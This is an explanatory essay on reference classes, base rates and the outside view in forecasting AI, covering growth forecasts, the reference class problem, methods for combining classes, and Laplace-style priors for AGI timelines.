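# Reference classes, base rates and the outside view in forecasting AI

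## What base rates, reference classes and the outside view are

Reference class forecasting predicts how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases, the *reference class*, and works out how often the outcome in question occurred among them, the *base rate*. If 30 of 100 comparable restaurants closed within three years, the base rate is 30%, and that is a reasonable first guess at the chance that a similar new restaurant will close within three years. Insurers set premiums in much the same way. The method is harder to apply to artificial intelligence, because the outcomes people most want to forecast have never happened, and it is far from obvious which past events resemble them.

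Economic growth is a good example. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. The question is whether AI will speed growth up tenfold, to 30% a year, which would double output in under three years.

One sensible comparison for AI is with earlier inventions such as computers, electricity, cars and aeroplanes, which all changed how people live without making economic growth accelerate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concedes that if these are the right comparison, the chance of explosive growth is low, though it goes on to argue that economic theory outweighs this record. Davidson (2021) similarly observes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up.

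The other comparison is with growth over a much longer period. In the data that Davidson uses, the growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Growth has therefore risen tenfold twice, first over more than 6,000 years and then over about 500. Extending that pattern gives 30% growth within a few decades. One simple curve that fits the data back to 10,000 BCE implies infinite output by 2047, which is a good reason not to take the curve literally. Davidson gives some weight to both comparisons, with more on the recent record for the near future, since its data are better, and more on the long record for distant dates. Based on the two trends alone, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it.

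Published forecasts differ about as much as the two comparisons do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios that include the economist Daron Acemoglu's modest boost, a Goldman Sachs estimate that wide adoption would add 7% to world output over ten years, and the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. Most economists stay close to the recent record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected US growth of about 3.5% a year even in a scenario where, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Some argued from reference classes, noting that earlier general-purpose technologies (those,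 such as electricity, that spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions) took decades to raise productivity, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

### The vocabulary

These economists took what psychologists call the *outside view*, which means they forecast from the record of similar cases without modelling the details of the present one. The *inside view* is a forecast from the details and causes of the case at hand. Davidson's report also includes an inside-view argument. If AI systems could replace human researchers, more ideas would lead to more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, so growth would be self-reinforcing. Someone can accept every step of that argument and still be uneasy that nothing of the kind has happened in 150 years, and much of the debate about AI is between people who disagree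 about how much that unease should count.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers set different thresholds for it, and some prefer to define the system by its effects. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year. Two forecasts of "when AGI arrives" may therefore refer to different events.

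The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also included 38 highly accurate forecasters, or *superforecasters*, people selected for their results in past forecasting tournaments. Its bar was a place in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or an excellent record on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The usual measure of such accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probabilities a person gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

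### The curriculum team

The standard illustration of the two views comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls persuading officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education in the 1970s that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making, then putting together a team to write the textbook. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum development expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After a year of Friday afternoon meetings, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had run a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

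Next he asked Fox to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and to recall how long they had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had taken between seven and ten years. When asked how the present team compared with those teams, Fox said it was a little below average.

Fox himself had just written down an estimate of about two years. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own forecast until Kahneman's question. After hearing his answer, the group dropped the subject and carried on as before. The 1993 telling, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints, adds that the people in the room were professionals in the logic of forecasting and that none of them disputed the relevance of Fox's figures. The book took eight more years, by which time the ministry had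 lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman's explanation of the error also explains why the outside view can work. The team had extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were the easy ones, written when commitment was highest. Divorces, illnesses and problems with bureaucracies then slowed the project. Each of these was too unlikely to put in a plan, but some trouble of this sort was very likely. A planner using the inside view has to think of such events to allow for them. Fox's figures for other teams already included the delays caused by those teams' own divorces and illnesses, so nobody had to think of them.

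The story is weak evidence because it concerns a single project and its reference class was only the teams one man could remember. Kahneman himself calls the forecast's accuracy "a fluke" and bases his case on the more general claim that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo stated the distinction formally in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on how managers treat risk. They argued that people tend to see each decision as unique and so anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. The outside view relies on figures from past cases that resemble the present one in the ways that matter, without trying to predict the project's course in detail. They argued that when people apply both methods with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate.

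A forecaster can still use what is known about the particular case. Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York City should start from the average for women there, then guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team. Fox's remark that the curriculum team was below average was likewise a reason to make an already pessimistic forecast slightly more pessimistic.

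Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for planners. The planner first finds a class of past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, then works out how the results of those projects were distributed, and finally places the new project within that distribution. This produces a range with probabilities, which is more useful than a single base rate for forecasting a duration or an amount. AI forecasters face two limits that Flyvbjerg admits. The method may miss outcomes that have no precedent, and the right class is harder to find when the project involves new and unfamiliar technology.

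### How the term spread in debates about AI

In October 2005, the economist Robin Hanson discussed the distinction between inside and outside views in a book review he posted to a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In the review, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested that people may overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an invention instead of looking at how long similar inventions have taken.

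Hanson later used the idea more freely. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes his blog post about a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he felt sure that pieces were missing after trying every place they could go. Each time he overruled the feeling because so many missing pieces were improbable. In the end, one piece was missing. His reasoning was sensible and resembled Kahneman's advice, but he had no list of past puzzles and did not count how often pieces were missing.

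Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected to applying the lesson to large historical questions. The experiments behind it concerned cases very similar to earlier ones, as this year's Christmas shopping is to last year's. The invention of the Internet is much less like the invention of agriculture. Yudkowsky predicted "reference class tennis", in which each side puts forward its favourite comparison and nobody can settle which is right.

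By 2021 people were using the phrase "outside view" much more broadly still. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had studied the research on superforecasters and become enthusiastic about the outside view. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the practices he had heard people, himself included, describe as taking the outside view. The table gives the seven general practices on his list.

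| Practice | An example about AI | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Estimate when transformative AI will arrive from four sets of past cases, as Davidson did | Counts of past cases |
| Trend extrapolation | AGI would make world output soar, so extend the curve of world output and see when it soars | A fitted curve |
| Averaging of methods | Find one model of AI progress convincing, but give it only half the weight | Several methods, weighted by intuition |
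| Correction for bias | People who expect AGI soon are the ones drawn to the subject, so move the date later | A guess at the size of the bias |
| Deference to crowds | Adopt the result of an expert survey, or trust the market | Other people's forecasts |
| Distrust of weird claims | The whole thing sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult, so discount it | A sense of strangeness |
| Bare priors | Call the event rare and surprising, and give it a low probability | Often intuition alone |

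Kokotajlo listed things people call the outside view and things people call the inside view, and Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive is on both lists. It looks like an inside view compared with a plain extrapolation of economic growth, but like an outside view compared with trusting the head of an AI company. Strictly speaking, Davidson's long-run growth curve belongs in the second row of the table, because it is a line through data points and nobody has counted how often such lines matched later data.

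Kokotajlo objects to the phrase "outside view" partly because it is ambiguous. "On the outside view this seems unlikely" might rest on a dataset or on a feeling that the idea is odd. His more serious objection is that the outside view earned its reputation from studies of reference-class forecasts, and people then claim that reputation for whatever else they call an outside view. His clearest example is correction for bias. The original finding was that a reference class can correct a bias. Someone who moves a forecast date back a few years to offset colleagues' enthusiasm has used intuition to decide how far to move it, and has probably not looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class at all.

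Kokotajlo's post opens with an extreme example of this confusion. Somebody had told him that because no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid climb from human-level AI to something far beyond it), we could learn about one only from outside-view considerations. He thought this was exactly backwards, because it would take a long record of past takeoffs to make the outside view useful.

He said that each of these practices has its place, even the distrust of weird claims, but he proposed that people permanently stop saying "outside view" and instead name the practice they are using. At Yudkowsky's prompting, he also distinguished a reference class, which needs a fair number of cases and a close resemblance, from an *analogy*, which falls short on at least one of the two.

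The proposal had some influence. *Inside vs. outside view*, another reference entry, on the Effective Altruism Forum, now notes that some people want to avoid both terms. One reviewer of the post on LessWrong objected that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", yet nobody concludes that those words should be dropped. On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word means to stop using it for a while in order to see what one meant by it, and the reviewer thought a permanent ban missed the point of the exercise. The reviewer had found the broad distinction very helpful in reaching true beliefs, remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" as doing more harm than good in conversations, and thought it would be enough to ask people what they mean.

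Another reviewer agreed that the label "outside view" had given some arguments too much authority, including Hanson's picture of history as a series of jumps from farming to industry to AI. But the reviewer kept the terms "outside view" and "inside view" because most items on Kokotajlo's first list involve looking at patterns, while most on the second involve looking at mechanisms. Used this way, "outside" describes an argument without implying that science has endorsed it.

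Kokotajlo called the milder version of his advice sensible and stood by the stronger one. He accepted that the items on the first list may have something in common, but saw no good evidence that it improves forecasts. Both sides had only anecdotes about whether the ban helps or hurts conversation, and he suggested a poll. He seems to be right about the borrowed credibility, which neither reviewer defended. Expert surveys and trend lines may well be reliable, but a study of how students or planners forecast from their own past projects cannot show that they are.

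From here on, "outside view" means only what Kahneman and Lovallo meant by it: a forecast based on the record of similar cases, without modelling the details of the present one. The term does not cover trend lines, surveys or hunches about bias, which are named separately. Of the two answers to the growth question, the one based on past general-purpose technologies is the better example of the method. Those technologies form a reference class, though a small one, and people can reasonably dispute whether AI belongs in it. The other answer is based on two earlier tenfold rises in the growth rate, the first spread over more than 6,000 years, and is closer to an analogy.

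## Why a case has no single correct reference class, and how several can be combined

Deciding whether AI belongs with electricity and computers or with farming and industry is a modern case of an old problem in probability. The logician John Venn described it in the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*, using an imaginary John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. To estimate whether Smith will live to sixty-one, someone could use the death rate of fifty-year-old Englishmen or of people with tuberculosis, and the two would give very different answers. Smith has countless other properties, and each one puts him in another class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the *reference class problem*.

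Lawyers can exploit the lack of a single correct reference class, as Cheng (2009) explains in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*. Suppose a woman gets cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. A low estimate of her risk before the spill helps her case, so her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The other side compares her with smokers, because she smokes. Both classes are sensible, so common sense cannot choose between them, though a jury would reject an arbitrary class such as women who like sushi and own blue handbags. People who argue about AI are in much the same position, and they also often know which answer a class will give before they propose it.

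### Reichenbach's rule and where it fails

Reichenbach's rule in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is often good advice. Someone who knows what share of dogs have fleas, and what share of dachshunds do, should use the dachshund figure for a neighbour's dachshund. Thorn uses a similar example in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, then goes through the cases where the rule fails.

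The narrowest class contains only the neighbour's dog. Its flea rate is either 0% or 100%, and the only way to find out which is to inspect the dog. Reichenbach's condition about reliable statistics rules out a class that narrow but leaves open how narrow the class should be. Every added property makes the class more like the case but also makes it smaller. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, points to the standard measure of the resulting loss of precision. The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so cutting a class to a quarter of its size doubles the error.

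A forecaster can also rig a reference class by choosing its members by their outcomes. Suppose someone predicts whether a dachshund called Flint will live to twelve using a class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before that age. This class includes Flint and is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, but almost none of its members reached twelve. The fault is obvious here, but a class such as "overhyped technologies" has it too, because a technology is included only if it has disappointed people.

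The rule gives no answer when a case belongs to two narrow classes and neither contains the other. Franklin quotes a puzzle from the 1950s that asks whether a Texan philosopher called Jones is a millionaire, if 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Reichenbach thought that we can't draw a conclusion until someone collects those figures. This doesn't help with AGI, because the class we would need figures for is empty. No past general-purpose technology could also do the work of the scientists who improved it.

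Some philosophers think Reichenbach gave up too early. If the two rates are 40% and 60%, Thorn finds it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies somewhere between them. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, goes further and derives a single figure. If the outcome has a rate of r₁ in one class and r₂ in the other, the probability is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

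The formula comes from pairing every member of one class with every member of the other, keeping only the pairs in which both members have the outcome or neither does, and finding the share of those in which both do. Thorn applies it to a man who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Among residents of south-facing flats, 60% own a car, and among third-floor residents, 40% do. The formula gives 50% for him, and also 50% for Jones.

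The formula amounts to multiplying the odds in the two classes, which gives badly wrong answers for rare events. Two classes with a rate of 1% each give a probability of about 0.01%. That makes sense only if the outcome has a rate of 50% in the wider population, so that belonging to each class is separate evidence against it. If the wider rate is also 1%, belonging to either class is no evidence, and the probability should stay at 1%. A forecaster who knows the wider rate can correct for this by dividing the product of the odds by the odds in the wider population. The correction assumes that membership in one class is independent of membership in the other, both among cases with the outcome and among cases without it.

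### Why a different theory of probability does not help

Venn and Reichenbach defined probability as a rate within a class, so the reference class problem looked like a defect of their theory. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rival theories have it as well. The classical theory divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of equally likely ones, so the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. In the logical theory, probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence considered. The propensity theory treats probability as the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome, but any real set-up is of many kinds. In the subjective theory, probability is a person's degree of belief, and if the theory also requires beliefs to match known frequencies, the person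 still has to know which frequencies to match.

Some versions of these theories avoid the reference class problem. The most permissive subjective theory requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another, so a person could give AGI by 2040 a probability of 2% or 98% and be equally consistent. Some propensity theories give each single event its own propensity, regardless of its kind. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probability guide their beliefs or actions.

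Hájek argues that every probability is conditional on something, much as every distance is a distance from somewhere. On this view, Smith has no single probability of living to sixty-one. He has one probability as an Englishman of fifty, another as a man with tuberculosis, and so on. This removes the puzzle of which figure is the true one, but Hájek concedes that it leaves open which one a person should rely on, and a forecaster still has to decide that.

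### Many predictions and single cases

Hospitals and insurers are in a better position because they make thousands of similar predictions and see how they turn out. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) shows how much this helps. A hospital might have two statistical models that predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both are right on average for every group the hospital has checked, such as diabetics or people over seventy, but they disagree about many individual patients.

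Roth and Tolbert turn the disagreement into a reference class. The hospital finds all the patients on whom the models differ by more than, say, five percentage points. It splits them according to which model gives the higher figure and takes the larger group. The two models' average predictions for that group are more than five points apart, so whatever share of the patients came back, at least one model's average must be wrong by more than 2.5 points. The hospital corrects that model, which lowers its Brier score, and then looks for disagreements again. Each correction lowers a score by at least a certain amount and no score can fall below zero, so the process must eventually end, with the models close to agreement on most patients. If both models start with Brier scores of 0.1 or lower, Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records are enough to bring them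 within five points of each other for 95% of patients, with 95% confidence.

The procedure needs no judgement about which classes are natural, but it works by checking the models against outcomes for a large group of patients, and AGI will arrive for the first time only once. If one forecaster gives it a 5% chance by some date and another gives 40%, the class of cases they disagree about has only one member, and its outcome will come too late to correct either of them. Roth and Tolbert say that their method cannot solve the problem for a single case.

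A forecaster could try to get around this by running the procedure on thousands of smaller questions about AI, such as next year's benchmark scores. That would show whose forecasts of benchmark scores need correcting. But applying the correction to AGI would require assuming that the arrival of AGI belongs in the same class as a benchmark score, which brings back the original problem.

### Choosing one class from those on offer

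Cheng's proposal for the courts is to treat the choice of a class as a problem of *model selection*, which statisticians face when they decide how complicated a curve to draw through a set of points. A curve that wiggles through every point fits the accidents in the data and predicts new points badly. A very narrow class has the same weakness. A very broad class is like a straight line through points that clearly bend. Statisticians use several formulas to balance the two errors, and the best known is the Akaike information criterion,

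AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and L is the probability of the data under the model when those quantities are set to their best-fitting values. Lower scores are better.

Suppose 15 of 100 small projects failed, and 25 of 100 large ones. A single failure rate of 20% for all of them gives an AIC of 202.2, while separate rates of 15% and 25% give 201.0. A lower AIC is better, so the narrower classes are slightly better here. With only 20 projects of each size and the same failure rates, the single rate gives 42.0 and the separate rates give 43.4, so the broad class is better. The gap between small and large projects is as big as before, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance.

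AIC assumes a reasonably large number of independent cases, and both models must describe the same data. It also ranks only the classes that somebody has proposed. Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the best possible class, but a court only has to decide which side's class is better. Franklin thinks AIC is a respectable choice but prefers to start by asking which features correlate with the outcome. For instance, the number of bathrooms correlates with the price of a house, so it is relevant to a valuation. The ideal class then consists of the past cases that share all the relevant features. When too few cases share them all, the problem of the Texan philosopher remains, and Franklin calls it unsolved.

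AIC can only compare models of the same data, which is a serious obstacle in forecasting AI. A forecaster could use it to decide whether to split past inventions into electrical and mechanical ones, but not to choose between past inventions and past growth revolutions, because those are separate sets of data.

### Borrowing from similar cases

A forecaster can also avoid drawing a sharp line around a class and count every past case in proportion to how similar it is:

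p = Σ sᵢyᵢ / Σ sᵢ.

In this formula, yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred in past case i and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ is that case's similarity to the present one. Using an ordinary reference class is equivalent to setting every sᵢ to 1 or 0.

Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, tested a way of choosing reference classes by similarity, using data on 21,808 US firms between 1950 and 2019. For each firm, they selected the past firms most similar to it on a single measure and used the spread of those firms' later sales growth as the forecast. This assumes that growth depends smoothly on the measure and that the relationship is stable over time. The best classes grouped firms whose profit margins had recently changed by similar amounts. The standard classes, which group firms by industry, did worst for forecasts one,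 three and five years ahead. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, then matched firms on several measures at once. Condensing these measures into a few summary variables improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon.

The poor performance of industries as reference classes shows that a class can look natural and still forecast badly. Theising and colleagues could discover this because they had 303,628 yearly records on which to compare 336 versions of the method for each horizon. Nobody can run such a test for AI. Whether AI is more like electricity, because of its range of uses, or more like the human brain, because of what it does, depends on which similarities matter, and for now forecasters have to use judgement to weight them.

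*Partial pooling* is a compromise between a narrow class and a broad one. It uses a *hierarchical model*, which treats the rates of the narrow classes as scattered around a common average. For yes-or-no outcomes, if the rates follow what statisticians call a beta distribution, the estimate is

p = (k + m·p₀) / (n + m),

where k of the n cases in the narrow class had the outcome, p₀ is the average rate across classes, and m is large if the classes have similar rates and small if they vary a lot. Suppose the outcome occurred in two out of five cases in the narrow class, the average rate is 5% and m is 20. The estimate is then 3/25, or 12%, which is much nearer to 5% than to 40%. If it had occurred in 200 cases out of 500, the estimate would be 38.7%. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky recommended a similar correction for intuitive forecasts in 1979. They advised moving the forecast towards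 the average of the reference class, and moving it further if forecasts of that kind tend to be poor.

Partial pooling assumes that nothing known in advance marks the narrow class as unusual, but people who expect AI to transform the world reject this assumption. Estimating m also requires knowing how much rates vary across many classes, but debates about AI usually involve only a few.

### Averaging the rates

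The simplest way to combine a handful of classes is to average them. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) recommends weighting several classes by how relevant they seem, then adjusting the result with an inside view. For example, someone choosing a restaurant in a strange city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. If they have just eaten a berry that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, it makes sense to adjust the answer. Combining classes is appealing partly because a single class can give a suspiciously exact forecast. Muehlhauser quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody should be able to deduce from past growth revolutions that the next one will make the economy double every month to every year.

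The result depends heavily on the kind of average. Take three equally weighted classes in which the outcome occurred 1%, 5% and 40% of the time. The *average of probabilities*, Σ wᵢpᵢ, is 15.3%. The *average of log odds* starts by turning each rate into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 1 to 99, 5 to 95 and 40 to 60. The geometric mean of these odds, Π oᵢ^wᵢ, is about 0.071, which corresponds to a probability of 6.6%. (Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms.)

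Averaging probabilities is correct if exactly one class is right and each class's weight is the chance that it is the right one. A one-in-three chance that the true figure is 40% adds more than 13 percentage points to the average, however low the other two figures are. Averaging log odds makes more sense if all three rates are rough measurements of the same underlying odds, each as likely to be double the true odds as half of them. In that case, the 40% is probably a measurement that came out too high.

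Forecasters disagree about whether to average probabilities or log odds by default. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. In favour of log odds, Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that under certain assumptions geometric averages give the same answer as a Bayesian who treats other people's opinions as evidence. Averaging probabilities cannot do this except in trivial cases, at least when everyone starts from the same prior. These results are about combining the opinions of people who have already weighed the evidence, so they may not apply to combining reference classes.

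New evidence brings out another difference. The rule for adjusting a base rate is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose some evidence is three times as probable if the outcome will happen as if it will not. Updating on this evidence raises the average of probabilities from 15.3% to 35.2%, and the average of log odds from 6.6% to 17.5%. The forecaster could also update the three classes first, to 2.9%, 13.6% and 66.7%, and then average them. Averaging log odds still gives 17.5%, but averaging probabilities gives 27.7% instead of 35.2%.

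People often see this as a flaw in averaging probabilities, but it disappears if the forecaster also updates the weights. Evidence for the outcome is more likely to appear if the outcome is common, so it is also evidence that the 40% class is the right one. In this example, that class's weight should rise from 33% to 46%, and the average is then 35.2% whether the forecaster averages or updates first.

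Averaging log odds has its own inconsistency, because the result can depend on how the forecast period is divided. Suppose one class gives a 1% chance of AGI in the 2030s and 1% in the 2040s, and another gives 40% for each decade. Averaging the log odds separately for each decade gives 7.6% per decade, or 15.2% in total. Over both decades together, the classes give 2% and 80%, and averaging those log odds gives 22.2%. Averaging the probabilities gives 41% either way. A single class with a rate of zero also makes the combined probability zero when log odds are averaged, so using this method for an unprecedented event requires a way to estimate a nonzero rate from no occurrences.

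Averaging probabilities seems the better default for AI, since people mostly disagree about which comparison is right rather than how to measure an agreed rate. Still, it is a strong assumption that exactly one class is right. A reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed to a 2011 study by Monteith and colleagues in which standard Bayesian model averaging often did worse than cruder methods because it assumes that exactly one model is right. It did better when the researchers let it consider mixtures of models as well as single ones.

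### Double counting and overlap

The likelihood ratio in the worked example is safe to use only if the base rate doesn't already reflect the evidence. Suppose the 40% class consists of technologies that attracted enormous investment, and the new evidence is that AI has attracted enormous investment. The 40% already reflects this, so raising it to 66.7% would count the same fact twice. The adjustment still makes sense for the other two classes if investment on that scale was unusual among their members.

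The same thing can happen less obviously when nearly all members of a class share a feature that did not define it. The ratio to use is the feature's frequency among class members with the outcome divided by its frequency among class members without it. If nearly every member has the feature, that ratio is close to 1.

Classes can also share cases. Suppose the 1% class is inventions since 1900 and the 5% class is electrical inventions, most of which also date from after 1900. Equal weights would give two thirds of the total to nearly the same body of evidence. A rough remedy is to treat the two as one class, giving each a quarter of the weight and the 40% class half. The table applies both corrections to the worked example.

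| Treatment of the three classes | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, before the evidence | 15.3% | 6.6% |
| Equal weights, with the likelihood ratio of 3 applied to the average | 35.2% | 17.5% |
| Equal weights, with the ratio applied only to the 1% and 5% classes | 18.9% | 12.8% |
| The 1% and 5% classes split one share, with the ratio applied to the average | 45.1% | 27.1% |

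If the 5% and 40% classes overlapped instead, the figures in the last row would be 28.5% and 11.5%. The same three rates and the same piece of evidence can therefore lead to estimates from 11.5% to 45.1%, depending on choices that forecasters seldom report.

### Where the classes come from

All these methods start from an existing list of classes. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) argues that the list depends on a theory of how the world works. Its example is the price of Tesla shares, which stood at $1,800 at the time of writing. Over the previous year the price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the time, so the share's own history was a useless guide to its level. Reference classes made up of all shares, car makers' shares or shares that had risen ninefold in a year were no better. Someone who thinks of share prices as random walks will instead look at how much similar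 shares move, and then the exact choice of shares hardly matters. In forecasting tournaments, Manheim, a superforecaster, read the probabilities off the prices of options, and he reports that he easily beat other superforecasters who built their own models from historical data.

Choosing a reference class is harder for other questions, such as whether the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will survive. One could look at North Korean men of his age, at his own family, or at dictators of small countries. Manheim would prefer to use dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is the only member of that class.

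Manheim's post ends by recommending several models at once, which disappointed some readers. One offered $100 to anyone who could work out how to weight the classes properly. Another doubted that this was possible, because there is no definite set of possible classes and the ones that come to mind are a biased selection. Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing but not the real answer. He expected that on difficult questions a forecaster who combined reference classes with an understanding of causes would beat one who only looked for better classes, but he had not tested this.

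Manheim's last example is the effect of AI over the following decade. He guesses that Hanson would compare AI with other supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, while Yudkowsky might compare it with the evolution of intelligence, but much faster. Each class is reasonable if one accepts the view of AI behind it, and looks arbitrary otherwise. Someone who gives Hanson's class a weight of 70% is in effect saying Hanson's view of AI is 70% likely to be right, and can defend that number only by arguing about the view.

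## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

Nobody has built AGI, so its base rate is zero, like that of anything that has not happened yet. Using that rate as the probability would imply that nothing can happen for the first time. It would also treat no occurrences in three trials the same as none in three million, though the longer record is much stronger evidence that the event is unlikely. An event with a 1% chance each year still has a 37% chance of not happening in a century.

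The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n trials. If the event occurs with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as an upper bound with 95% confidence. For example, a drug that has killed none of 300 patients might still kill 1 in 100.

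For a best guess, the usual formula is the *rule of succession*. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed it for the question of how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2),

which is 1/(n + 2) if all n trials failed. Laplace assumed that the unknown chance of success was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. To see where the formula comes from, imagine drawing that unknown chance as a random number between 0 and 1. Then draw another random number for each trial, and count the trial as a success if its number is lower than the original one. After n failures, the original number is the lowest of the n + 1 drawn so far. The next trial succeeds only if its number is the lowest of all n + 2, and the chance of that is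 1/(n + 2).

The *Jeffreys prior*, a common alternative, gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1, because many things happen either almost always or almost never. Its estimate is (s + ½)/(n + 1), which is about half of Laplace's after a run of failures.

| Failures in a row | Jeffreys estimate | Laplace estimate | Rule-of-three bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 30% (26% if calculated exactly) |
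| 64 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

### Sixty-four years without AGI

The middle row of the table covers AI research from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to 2020. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. His definition of AGI also requires that the system cost no more than a human doing the same work.

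Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of 16 more years without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. The Jeffreys prior gives about 11% for the same period. The rule of three hardly narrows the estimate, since its upper bound of 4.7% a year would make AGI by 2036 slightly more likely than not.

Davidson rejects the 20% because the same rule gives implausibly high probabilities for 1956. Laplace's formula gives a 50% chance of success before any trial has taken place, so the Dartmouth researchers should have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and a forecast that was much too optimistic at the start is still too optimistic after 64 failures. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length.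 The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

The same mistake underlies the popular rule that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. A month-old building will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The most important is the *first-trial probability*, f, the chance of success the forecaster assigns to the first attempt before anyone has seen a result.

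The number of *virtual successes*, v, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's formula is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record, and v is the number of imaginary successes. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/f + n/v).

Laplace's rule has f = 1/2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior has f = 1/2 and v = 1/2. If f is 1/100, then 50 failures reduce the estimate to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/600 is too large, because 50 failures would not be very surprising if the annual chance were 1%. He thinks the drop to 1/105 is too small. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

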